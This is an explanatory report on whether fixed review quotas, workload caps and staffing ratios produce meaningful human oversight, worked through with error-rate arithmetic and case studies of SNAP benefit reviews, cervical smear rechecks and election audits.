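# Do fixed review quotas and staffing ratios produce meaningful human oversight?

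## What numerical oversight rules require, and the arithmetic behind them

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person follows what the system does, judges its decisions and can step in to change them. Laws and company policies usually set qualitative requirements, such as competent reviewers and checks that match the risk. A numerical oversight rule instead sets an amount, such as the share of decisions that someone must recheck or the number of machines that one supervisor may watch. Some of the best-known numerical rules come from medicine and predate today's AI systems. These rules are appealing because an inspector can count reviewed files or people on a shift in an afternoon, while finding out whether those people noticed anything takes much longer.

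The rules come in four kinds. Some set the share of cases that get a second look. Federal regulations in the eCFR require American laboratories to recheck at least 10 percent of the cervical smear cases that a first reader has called negative. Others set the number of readers per case. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act bars users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though governments may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where they find it disproportionate. Workload caps limit how much one person may judge in a day. The American regulations limit a smear reader to 100 slides in 24 hours and forbid laboratories to use that limit as a performance target. Staffing ratios set the number of people per unit they supervise. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on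 Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis.

A review quota sets the share of cases that people see, and a reader rule sets how many opinions each case gets. The cap of 100 slides over a workday of at least eight hours allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. A staffing ratio limits how thinly each person's attention is spread. None of these four rules covers whether the reviewer recognises a wrong decision on seeing it.

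Apart from the two-person check, Article 14 contains no figures. It requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, with measures in proportion to the risk. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the law lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Technical standards should fill in the detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, a company largely has to decide for itself how many of its system's decisions to check.

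### What makes oversight meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. It defines "effective" oversight as having a real and positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. In practice, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since both require decisions to turn out better with the person involved than without.

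This is a demanding standard, and complying with a quota is not enough to meet it. An agency whose staff open 5% of files and approve every one complies with a 5% rule without improving any decisions. Agreement between person and machine is also hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool was good and officers were right to follow it, or that they weren't exercising any judgment. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how many ratings were wrong and how many of those the officers changed.

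### Catching errors, measuring them, deterring them

People review decisions for at least three reasons: to catch individual errors, to measure how often errors happen, and to deter carelessness in whoever is responsible. The same number of reviews can be ample for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, has separate arrangements for measuring, catching and deterring errors. To measure them, states draw a random sample of households every month, and auditors reopen each file, interview the household again and collect fresh evidence of its circumstances. The Department of Agriculture uses the results to calculate each state's payment error rate, which is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. To catch errors, an experienced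 member of staff can briefly check a case before the money goes out. In one state these checks took under five minutes a case when staff looked only at income, and about seven and a half when they looked at more. As a deterrent, from October 2027 a state whose payment error rate is 6% or higher must pay at least 5% of the cost of its residents' benefits, a bill that could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states.

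Which cases to review depends on the purpose. Measuring the error rate requires random review, because otherwise auditors can't project the result to the whole caseload. Targeted review is better for catching errors, because it selects cases that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if they were. Many states already use statistical models to find such cases. The error rate among them is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole caseload, because the selection is meant to produce a higher rate.

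Deterrence can work with a small sample if nobody can predict which cases will be checked and a bad result has consequences. The Chinese Ministry of Transport wants inspections of driverless-vehicle operators to follow a principle called "double random, one open". According to a translator's note, this means that both the inspectors and those they inspect are chosen at random, and the results are made public. A penalty can also prompt responses its designers did not intend. According to Chohlas-Wood, some states facing the new SNAP charges have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

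The EDPS points out that when reviewers sample past decisions, the harm may already have happened by the time they find a mistake. This delay nearly defeats the purpose of a review meant to catch errors, though it hardly matters if the review is meant to measure them.

### The share of errors that a review corrects

When the purpose is to catch errors, three quantities multiply:

share of errors corrected = coverage × reviewer sensitivity × correction rate

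Coverage is the share of decisions that a person reviews. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of errors in reviewed decisions that the reviewer recognises. The correction rate is the share of recognised errors that somebody fixes in time to matter.

Suppose a hypothetical system makes 100,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors. Staff review a random 5% of the decisions, or 5,000, which include about 50 of the errors. If the reviewers recognise 60% of those, they catch 30. If all 30 are fixed in time, the review corrects 3% of the day's errors. If a fifth of the fixes come too late, it corrects 2.4%.

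Of the 970 errors that slip past, reviewers never saw 950 and missed the other 20. Better reviewers would not help much here, since even perfect ones would catch only 50 errors. Under random review, the share of errors corrected cannot exceed the share of decisions reviewed, so a 5% quota can correct at most 5% of errors. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions at the same 60% sensitivity would catch 600 errors, but the other 400 would go out with a person's approval.

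The ceiling changes if the cases are not chosen at random. Suppose that, in the invented system, a risk score selects 5,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong. The reviewers now see 250 errors and recognise 150, or 15% of all errors, for the same amount of work. The formula now uses the share of *errors* that reaches a reviewer instead of the share of *decisions*. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and that appointing competent people does not determine which ones do.

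The contents of the file limit even a careful reviewer's sensitivity. A SNAP reviewer can compare the payslip with the wages a caseworker entered and spot a typing mistake. But if the applicant never mentioned a job, the income from it does not appear in the documents, and the reviewer's sensitivity to that error is roughly zero. The monthly auditors might find it because they interview the household again.

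Double reading, in which two people judge the same case and a set procedure settles their disagreements, can help. If each reader recognises 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of errors, so joint sensitivity rises to 84%. The gain is smaller if both readers tend to miss errors in the same difficult cases.

A reviewer may recognise an error and let it stand because they expect trouble for overruling the machine, or because their manager counts cases closed per hour. People who discuss oversight tend to skip the correction rate, perhaps because it seems obvious that someone who sees a mistake will fix it. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the system must let the operator intervene, and the operator needs the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit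 the role. Information mostly affects sensitivity, while the other three affect much of what happens after the reviewer notices an error. Chohlas-Wood combines detection and correction in one figure for a simulation, assuming that a ten-minute check of one part of a SNAP case has a 50% chance of finding and correcting whatever is wrong there.

### What the same reviews say about the error rate

The 5,000 reviews that corrected 3% of the errors are much more useful for measuring the error rate. For a random sample of n decisions and a true error rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 1% and n at 5,000, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points. The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so 5,000 random reviews would give nearly the same precision for a system making ten million decisions a day.

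That margin holds only if reviewers recognise every error, but these reviewers recognise 60%. They will record about 30 errors in 5,000 decisions, a rate of 0.6%. With a margin of about 0.2 points, the operator would report an error rate between 0.4% and 0.8%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. A larger sample would narrow the range but not correct for the errors reviewers miss.

Reviewers make the opposite mistake as well, marking correct decisions as errors. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a methods paper from epidemiology, sets out how the two combine. In the terms used here:

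observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In the invented sample, the reviewers miss 20 errors. If they also wrongly object to 0.4% of the 4,950 correct decisions, they add about 20 false errors, and the reported error rate is 1%, which is correct only because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. With more false alarms than that, the report overstates the error rate. The false-alarm rate at which the mistakes cancel out depends on how common real errors are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI labelling of online content, where the measured figure overstates the problem at low true rates and understates it at higher ones.

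Turning the equation round gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With no false alarms, 0.6% divided by 0.6 recovers the true 1%. This correction works only if the operator knows both the reviewers' sensitivity and their false-alarm rate, which is a demanding requirement. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the reviews carry no information about the error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that risky or widely seen items may also be the hardest to judge, so sensitivity measured on a convenient set of test cases can be wrong for the real mix. The remedy is to measure it on cases drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample.

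When a weak reviewer reports zero errors, no formula can recover the number missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. Where the judge reported no defects, human review confirmed 23. Correcting an observed rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or below, and the same algebra applies to a human reviewer who never objects. An operator who wants to use a low error count as evidence therefore needs some independent check on the reviewer.

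One such check is the seeded test, in which someone places a case with a known error among the real ones and records whether the reviewer notices. The EDPS describes an airport security version called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray stream at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one. Another check is a slower, deeper second review of a random subset of cases, like the SNAP audits.

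### Why a percentage fails in small systems

Reviewing a fixed percentage of decisions produces much more evidence when there are many decisions than when there are few. The chance that n randomly selected decisions include at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is again the error rate. Here, 1 − p is the chance that one decision is correct, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are.

With 5,000 reviews and a 1% error rate, reviewers are almost certain to find at least one error. A small agency whose system makes 200 decisions a month, with the same error rate and the same 5% quota, would review only ten. The chance that at least one of those ten is wrong is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see, the chance that they find one falls to about 6%. The agency will therefore report no errors in most months, but this is very weak evidence that the system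 is accurate, because ten correct decisions out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 26%.

At this error rate, the staff would need to review 299 decisions to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, but the system makes only 200 decisions a month. They could review every decision or pool reviews from several months, but they couldn't tell from the 5% quota that they need to do one or the other.

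### Reviewer time

All of these calculations assume that reviewers have time to do the reviews. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available.

At five minutes each, the 5,000 daily reviews in the invented system take 417 hours, or about 70 people reviewing for six hours a day. Covering all 100,000 decisions would take nearly 1,400 people. If the operator employs only 35, it must either leave half the quota undone or limit each review to two and a half minutes. An operator that has to show an inspector it met the 5% quota will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

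Naito presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but cites evidence from patent offices that reviews get worse when examiners have less time. When a promotion cut an examiner's hours per application, the examiner searched less and granted more, and the patents were less valid on average. If the load grows by 30% a year, it catches up with a doubling of review capacity in only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings, and accepts that an institution that controls its own caseload may be able to keep pace.

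Making every review as deep as possible can reduce the total number of errors caught, because fewer cases get reviewed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with planted errors and a limited number of lookups in the companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups on one defective draft catch one error, while one lookup on each of nine defective drafts catches about 2.9 on average. The test used 25 defective drafts per setting and no human reviewers. A person also has to read a case before checking it, and a review too short for that will catch almost nothing, so at some point making reviews shorter must stop helping.

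An operator who spreads the same staff over more cases may well correct more errors but learn less about how many there are, because a reviewer limited to one lookup would report about a third of the true error rate.

### How attention fails

Reviewer sensitivity also depends on factors other than time, including automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The AI Act names this bias and requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it. Automation bias lowers the sensitivity term in the formula because the errors reviewers need to catch are the cases in which the machine's suggestion is wrong.

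The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who would spot most errors in a batch full of mistakes may overlook many of the same errors when they occur once in a thousand cases. Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during long stretches of monitoring in which little goes wrong. The EDPS describes it as well documented among people who supervise automated systems, and notes that the rarity of failures contributes to it.

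Both effects mean that reviewers can become worse at catching errors as the system improves, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the invented system's true error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, so that the 5,000 daily reviews contain about five errors. If the rarity of errors has cut reviewer sensitivity from 60% to 30%, staff will recognise one or two a day. The reported error rate will then drop from 0.6% to 0.03%, a twentyfold fall, although the true rate fell only tenfold.

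## Rechecking one in ten cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches it under a microscope for cancer and changes that can lead to it. If the screener finds something suspicious, a pathologist also examines the slide. A slide that the screener calls negative may never be checked again, so a missed cancer can easily remain undetected.

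In November 1987, in a series that won a Pulitzer Prize, Walt Bogdanich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that cut-rate laboratories were giving screeners an incentive to rush. About one in four cancers went undetected, according to a summary by IRE, an American association of investigative journalists. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist interviewed in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), recalled that some screeners were paid by the case or worked to quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

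The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997) lists this kind of press coverage and charges of lax enforcement among the things that led to the *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (CLIA), which the U.S. Congress passed within a year of the press article. The law required the health secretary to set a maximum number of slides per person per day and criteria for rechecking, but it didn't contain either of the numbers that later became famous. It suggested random rechecks of negative slides and focused rechecks in high-risk groups.

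### How the quota and the cap fit together

Section 493.1274 of the federal *Laboratory Requirements* sets both the 10% recheck of negatives and the cap of 100 slides a day. A pathologist, supervisor or experienced screener must do the recheck. The laboratory must finish it before reporting the results, so it can first correct any error the reviewer recognises. A senior pathologist must also confirm every slide on which a screener reports an abnormality.

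The 10% must include both cases drawn at random from the whole caseload and cases from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer, but the rule doesn't fix the proportions. Inspectors expect laboratories to keep screeners from knowing which slides will go to the reviewer.

The workload cap is prorated for days shorter than eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may read at most 50 slides. Each screener also has a personal limit, which may be lower. The supervisor sets this limit using the results of the 10% recheck and a comparison of the screener's abnormal findings with the supervisor's own, and must reassess it at least every six months. On paper, a screener who does badly on the recheck should get fewer slides to read.

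This seldom seems to happen. Robert Bredt, who oversaw laboratory inspections for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he thought 95% to 99% of screeners had personal limits at the legal maximum. Nearly all of them may have deserved that limit, but the recheck may also produce too little evidence to justify a lower one for anyone.

### What the recheck finds

In a hypothetical laboratory, screeners call 50,000 smears negative in a year, including 250 that are abnormal. A random 10% recheck covers 5,000 slides, of which about 25 are abnormal. If the reviewers recognise 80% of those, they find 20, leaving 230 women with false negative results. At the 4.8 minutes per slide that the cap implies, the recheck takes 400 hours, or 20 hours for each abnormality found. Opponents argued that the new rules would raise the price of processing Pap tests, according to *Effect of the Clinical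 Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992).

The yield in this example, 0.4% of rechecked slides, is realistic. CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* tabulates results from real laboratories. In fifteen years of random samples covering at least a million smears, one independent laboratory found abnormalities in 0.3% to 0.7% of slides. A university laboratory rechecked 2,124 slides and found abnormalities in 0.2%, or about four.

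The same table shows how much the results depend on which slides are rechecked. At one state laboratory, rechecking found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of negatives and 1.5% of negatives from high-risk patients. The rate was 13.6% for earlier negatives from women who had since been diagnosed with a high-grade lesion, a serious precancerous change. This last check comes too late to prevent the original error, but CLIA laboratories must still do it, going back five years. If it changes a patient's current care, they must tell her doctor.

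An 80% detection rate for reviewers is probably too high. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites an earlier two-arm trial in which rechecking caught only 30% of missed slides when the threshold was atypical cells, the mildest category of abnormality. At higher thresholds, it caught none. The low-prevalence effect is likely here because more than 99 in 100 of the slides are normal and the rechecker knows that a colleague has already passed them. At 30% sensitivity, the invented laboratory's recheck would find seven or eight abnormalities instead of 20.

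Poor rechecking also makes the original screening look better than it was. CDC calculates a laboratory's false-negative rate by dividing the number of abnormal slides missed by the total number of abnormal slides. In its example, screeners find 20 abnormal slides in 1,000, a recheck of the other 980 finds five more, and the rate is 5/25, or 20%. But if the recheck caught only 30% of the remaining abnormal slides, the screeners would have missed about 17, and the true rate would be around 45%. Renshaw and colleagues report that most laboratories estimate their screening sensitivity at well above 95% from rechecks, while large blinded studies put it at around 80%.

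### Spotting a weak screener

Gill (2012), a cytology consultant, told a federal advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that laboratories have little incentive to recheck well. He described a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. That averages about 3,000 smears per screener. Even at 0.2%, the lowest error rate for random rechecking in CDC's table, a typical screener would have had about six errors, so finding none for half the staff suggests that the reviewers were missing errors.

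In a smaller laboratory, the results of rechecking also depend more on chance. Suppose two screeners each read 4,000 smears in six months, including 100 abnormal ones. The good screener misses five and the weak one misses 30. If reviewers recheck 10% of the smears and recognise 30% of the errors among them, each missed smear has a 3% chance of being found. The recheck then has about a 40% chance (0.97^30) of finding no errors by the weak screener, and an 86% chance of finding none by the good one. A supervisor who sees a clean record after six months therefore can't tell with much confidence which screener produced it. If the reviewers recognised 80% of errors, the weak screener's chance of a clean record would fall to 8%, but the good screener would have a 34% chance of at least one recorded error.

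Renshaw and colleagues used a different method, rapid prescreening, at a Montreal hospital laboratory. One screener looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded whether it needed review. Another then screened the slide fully without knowing that verdict. The full examination found abnormal slides that the quick look had missed, so the researchers could measure the quick look's sensitivity and correct their estimates for it. Over 16 months and 51,792 smears, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in the first half and 88% in the second. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread is probably chance, since one screener handled only 281 slides, but personal workload limits would need to reflect differences of this size.

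They also tested a cheaper measure, the share of slides that each screener calls abnormal. Its correlation with sensitivity was 0.83 in the first period but fell to 0.28 in the second, when the laboratory was only slightly more accurate. A low abnormal rate may therefore help identify weak screeners in a poor laboratory but be of little use in a better one.

### A quick look at every negative

British laboratories gave all negative smears a rapid review lasting about 60 seconds, instead of giving 10% of them a full second examination. By 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England were doing some version of this, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020). At least two Welsh laboratories ran tests seeded with known positive slides.

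The main evidence for this choice is *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Arbyn and Schenck, 2000), which pooled 14 studies. Rapid review found additional abnormalities in 0.18% of the slides reviewed. The paper compared this with pooled historical data from seven publications on full rechecks of random samples. A full recheck was more sensitive per slide, but when laboratories applied it to only 10% of negatives, it found 4.7 times fewer abnormalities overall and 7.9 times fewer high-grade lesions than rapid review.

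In the invented laboratory, a yield of 0.18% would mean about 90 abnormalities, compared with 20 from the 10% recheck. Rapid reviewers would recognise only 36% of the missed abnormalities they saw, instead of 80%, but they would see ten times as many. Rapid review would take more time in total. One minute for each of 50,000 slides is about 830 hours, and staff would then have to examine about 1,000 flagged slides properly to confirm the 90, because only 8.8% of flagged slides turn out to be abnormal. But this comes to about ten hours per abnormality found, half as much as the 10% recheck takes.

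The comparison is weakened by drawing on different laboratories and periods instead of testing both methods on the same slides. Gill rejects all rapid methods, arguing that they produce no measurable and lasting improvement. Still, the gap is large, and it is larger for high-grade lesions, which matter most.

Computers can also choose which slides to recheck. According to AACC's *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*, the system separates slides that need no further review from the rest, which it sorts into five groups by risk. When Wales adopted it in October 2012, staff had to check only about 20% of the samples that the machine had identified as negative. In a small study of automation-assisted rechecking in CDC's table, 3.4% of 435 negative smears proved abnormal. That is many times the yield of random rechecks, but the smears came from high-risk patients, so it is unclear how much of the difference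 was due to the software.

### Was 100 slides a safe limit?

Moriarty told Paxton that the original workload numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing." In *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the basis of the cap as expert consensus and presented a CDC timing study of 102 screeners. For slides examined entirely by hand, the median time was close to the 4.8 minutes that a cap of 100 implies, but slower screeners would need a lower cap. The study shows that 100 slides is a feasible pace for a typical screener, but not that screening is accurate at that pace.

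In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which automatically picks out 22 fields of view on each slide for a screener to examine. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, the slide is classed as negative. Otherwise the screener examines the whole slide. The FDA set the limit at 200 slides a day for this system and, five years later, at 170 for a competitor. Little evidence supported such speeds. In the ThinPrep trial, which involved eight screeners, the top rate of 320 slides a day came from multiplying one screener's fastest hourly rate by eight hours.

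Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of look. In July 2010 the FDA settled on a formula:

- fields of view only: 0.5 slides
- full manual review only: 1 slide
- fields of view followed by full manual review: 1.5 slides

A screener's daily total may not exceed 100. A slide counts as 0.5, or as 1.5 if it needs a full review. A screener who fully reviews one slide in five averages 0.7 per slide and can read at most 142 a day, while one who never needs a full review can read 200. Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field thought 1.5 was too harsh, because the screener already has an impression of the slide when the full review begins.

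Under the formula, a full review uses three times as much of the allowance as a quick one, so a laboratory that wants more slides per day benefits when its screeners decide that fewer slides need full review.

An experiment from the same year suggests how this could go wrong. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three screeners using the ThinPrep system for eight weeks. The screeners first worked at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a target about 15% higher still. Their average rose from about 87 slides a day to 118, and time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides given a full review fell from 25.2% to 20.1%, and the share called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3% (or 8.6%, if the screeners' individual counts are added up). Colleagues rechecked every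 slide, and the measured false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although that change alone could have been chance.

The researchers had told the screeners that the target was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one, and two used timers. They began to dismiss subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full review, and said afterwards that they had thought less about the patients and felt guilty about it. The study had three participants and no comparison group, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the decline.

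Under the FDA's 2010 formula, the fast pace of 118 slides counts as about 83, and the comfortable starting pace counts as 66. The fast pace is therefore well under the cap of 100, and about equal to the 84 slides the rule would allow for the 6.7 hours a day the screeners spent screening. If the result holds more widely, accuracy falls at a workload that the cap permits under this formula.

The American Society of Cytopathology (2012) advised laboratories using these machines to average no more than 70 slides a day, as the FDA counts them, and to limit screening to seven hours a shift. It also recommended a full review of at least 15% of slides, which limits how much speed a laboratory can gain by skipping full reviews. ASCT, the cytotechnologists' society, agreed in its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) that 100 slides a day was too high for automated screening.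 Most laboratories may already have been working more slowly. The ASCP (2012), a pathology society, cited a survey of 67 New York laboratories in which 59 reported rates of 69 or fewer slides a day and only three reported more than 90.

Not everyone wanted a lower limit. Bredt described laboratory directors who considered 100 arbitrary and believed that some screeners did better at higher speeds because they got into a rhythm. Gutierrez proposed that the imaging system calculate weights for each screener based on their recent work, starting with a pilot. This would fit the workload to each screener better than a single formula, but weights based on speed alone could reward screeners for hurrying.

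### The case for keeping the quota

The best argument for random rechecking is that, according to CDC, only it can give a laboratory's false-negative rate or allow a fair comparison with other laboratories. CDC says focused reviews can identify problem staff or practices. It adds that reviewers should examine each slide as they would in routine screening. A one-minute look doesn't meet that standard. To measure its false-negative rate, a laboratory has to analyse the random slides separately from the high-risk ones that the rule also puts into the 10%. It also needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a proposal to measure this by inserting known abnormal slides into the routine work.

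The quota may also deter carelessness. A screener who doesn't know which slides the reviewer will see has reason to read them all carefully, and a regulator can punish a laboratory with bad results. Federal regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994. When inspectors find that a screener has exceeded the workload limit, the laboratory must rescreen everything that person read that day. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch such a breach itself; he found them by checking the records with a calculator.

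Moriarty credits retrospective reviews, attention to rates of abnormal results and workload limits with improving cytology since 1988. She may well be right, given how bad some laboratories were, but the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of better sample preparation, imaging machines and testing for the virus that causes cervical cancer.

Cervical screening can also tolerate a weak recheck better than many other systems because women have repeated tests and the disease develops slowly. CDC calculates that if a laboratory misses 25% of abnormalities, the chance of missing the same lesion in three yearly tests is 0.25^3, or 1.6%. This calculation assumes the misses are independent, which is doubtful if the lesion is hard to sample or if the same careless laboratory reads all three slides.

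## Fixed-percentage audits and audits sized by risk

In every election, California officials check the machine count by recounting by hand the ballots from 1% of precincts, the small areas into which counties divide their voters. According to the California Secretary of State, officials must choose the precincts at random and only after the polls close, so anyone tampering with the count can't know which precincts to avoid. They must count in public, add a precinct for any contest that the first selection misses, and explain how they resolved each discrepancy. They may count more precincts, but the published procedure doesn't set a number of errors that would require them to.

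This 1% manual tally, like the 10% recheck of smears, checks the same share everywhere. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on fixed-percentage audits, and noted that the state laws requiring them don't seem to be based on "rigorously defended criteria."

### What 1% of precincts can show

McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, calculated how likely such audits are to find a miscount big enough to change the winner. They assumed that a miscount could move at most 20% of a precinct's votes from one candidate to another, because a bigger shift would look suspicious without any audit. Each moved vote changes the margin by two, so to reverse a result, the share of precincts with miscounts must be at least half the margin divided by 20%.

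In a race with 500 precincts, 500 voters in each and a margin of 1%, miscounts in 2.5% of the precincts, or 13, could reverse the result. A 1% tally would cover five precincts and have about a 12% chance of including at least one of the 13, so it would probably find no errors even if the wrong candidate had been declared the winner. In a statewide California race with the same margin and the same share of miscounted precincts, a 1% tally would cover about 220 of the nearly 22,000 precincts and have over a 99% chance of including a miscounted one.

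A higher fixed percentage can still be too low for a close race. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that with a margin of 0.9% in a district of 500 precincts, a 10% audit has a 72% chance of including a miscounted precinct, or only 41% if the miscounts are in the largest precincts. Raising the chance to 99% would require auditing nearly 300 precincts. With a margin of 5%, auditing fewer than 70 precincts is enough in a race of any size.

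Some proposals set a higher percentage for closer races, such as 10% of precincts when the margin is below 1% and 5% when it is between 1% and 2%. This helps, but the chance of detection falls where the percentage drops. In a 500-precinct race, it is about 75% just below a 1% margin and less than 50% at exactly 1%, because the sample halves. Someone who had already rigged the count could add a few more votes to get the smaller audit.

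### Counting until the evidence is strong enough

A risk-limiting audit sets how strong the evidence must be, and the number of ballots checked varies. As Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the winner. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that result replaces the machine's. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported winner actually lost. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of being corrected. This doesn't mean that 5% of certified winners actually lost, since most reported winners did win.

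The most efficient version is a ballot-level comparison audit, in which people read a paper ballot and compare it with the machine's record of that same ballot. Let m be the margin as a share of all ballots cast. One misread ballot can inflate the margin by at most two votes, so if the outcome is wrong, at least m/2 of the ballots must contain errors. The chance that n random ballots include none of these is at most (1 − m/2)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 6/m. Lindeman and Stark's method adds a safety factor of about 4%. For a 5% limit and a sample with no discrepancies, this gives:

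ballots needed = 6.2 / m

Discrepancies in the winner's favour make the audit longer. At a 10% risk limit and a 5% margin, the basic sample is 96 ballots. A ballot on which the machine overstated the margin by one vote adds 28 ballots to the sample, and a two-vote overstatement adds 140.

The table applies both kinds of audit to the race with 500 precincts.

| Margin | Chance that a 1% tally includes a miscounted precinct, if the outcome is wrong | Ballots needed for a comparison audit at a 5% risk limit |
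|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 62 |
| 5% | 49% | 125 |
| 2% | 23% | 311 |
| 1% | 12% | 623 |

The five precincts in the tally hold 2,500 ballots, so the comparison audit needs only a quarter as much counting even at a 1% margin, and it has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Counting whole precincts is inefficient because the 500 ballots in one precinct provide little information about the others. According to Lindeman and Stark, a random sample of 100 ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

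The formula doesn't include the number of ballots cast. In Colorado primaries audited at a 3% risk limit, the Republican contest for governor had a margin of 3.7% and an estimated sample of 195 ballots out of 1,073,075, according to figures from the Secretary of State. A Senate primary in Adams County had a slightly narrower margin and needed 210 out of 57,962. In Alamosa County, a commissioner contest had a 21% margin and needed only 35 out of 3,276. A 1% quota would have required more than 10,000 ballots in the first contest, about 580 in the second and 33 in the third, which is close to the risk-based sample only by coincidence.

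Many voting systems can't produce a record that staff can match to each paper ballot. Officials can then use a ballot-polling audit, which draws ballots at random and checks whether the reported winner is far enough ahead among them. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect this to take about 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots needed, but only doubles it in a comparison audit. The sample can still be tiny in a large election with a clear winner. Officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by checking about 97 of 13.7 million ballots.

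California's 2020 tally covered about 178,000 ballot cards but did not limit the risk of a wrong outcome. Stark estimates in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* that a newer method, which compares individual cards with precinct totals, could have confirmed the presidential result at a 5% risk limit with about 70 cards. The comparison is a little unfair because the tally also checked the other contests on those ballots, many of which were much closer.

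### What a small sample leaves out

Of the 97 ballots in the Obama example, about 24 would come from Los Angeles County and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined. A badly programmed machine in one of those small counties could easily escape notice as long as it didn't change who won the state. A fixed minimum, such as a 1% tally in every county, at least tests each county's equipment, even where it is a poor check on the outcome. McCarthy and colleagues oppose percentage rules but would still require a hand count of at least one precinct per county to check the equipment.

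Risk-limiting audits also depend on a complete set of paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots.

The method also assumes that auditors recognise every discrepancy in the ballots they read, which is a reviewer sensitivity of 100%. This is reasonable for a filled-in oval but much less so for a medical image or a benefits file. If auditors recognised only 60% of discrepancies, they would need about 104 ballots instead of 62 at a 10% margin.

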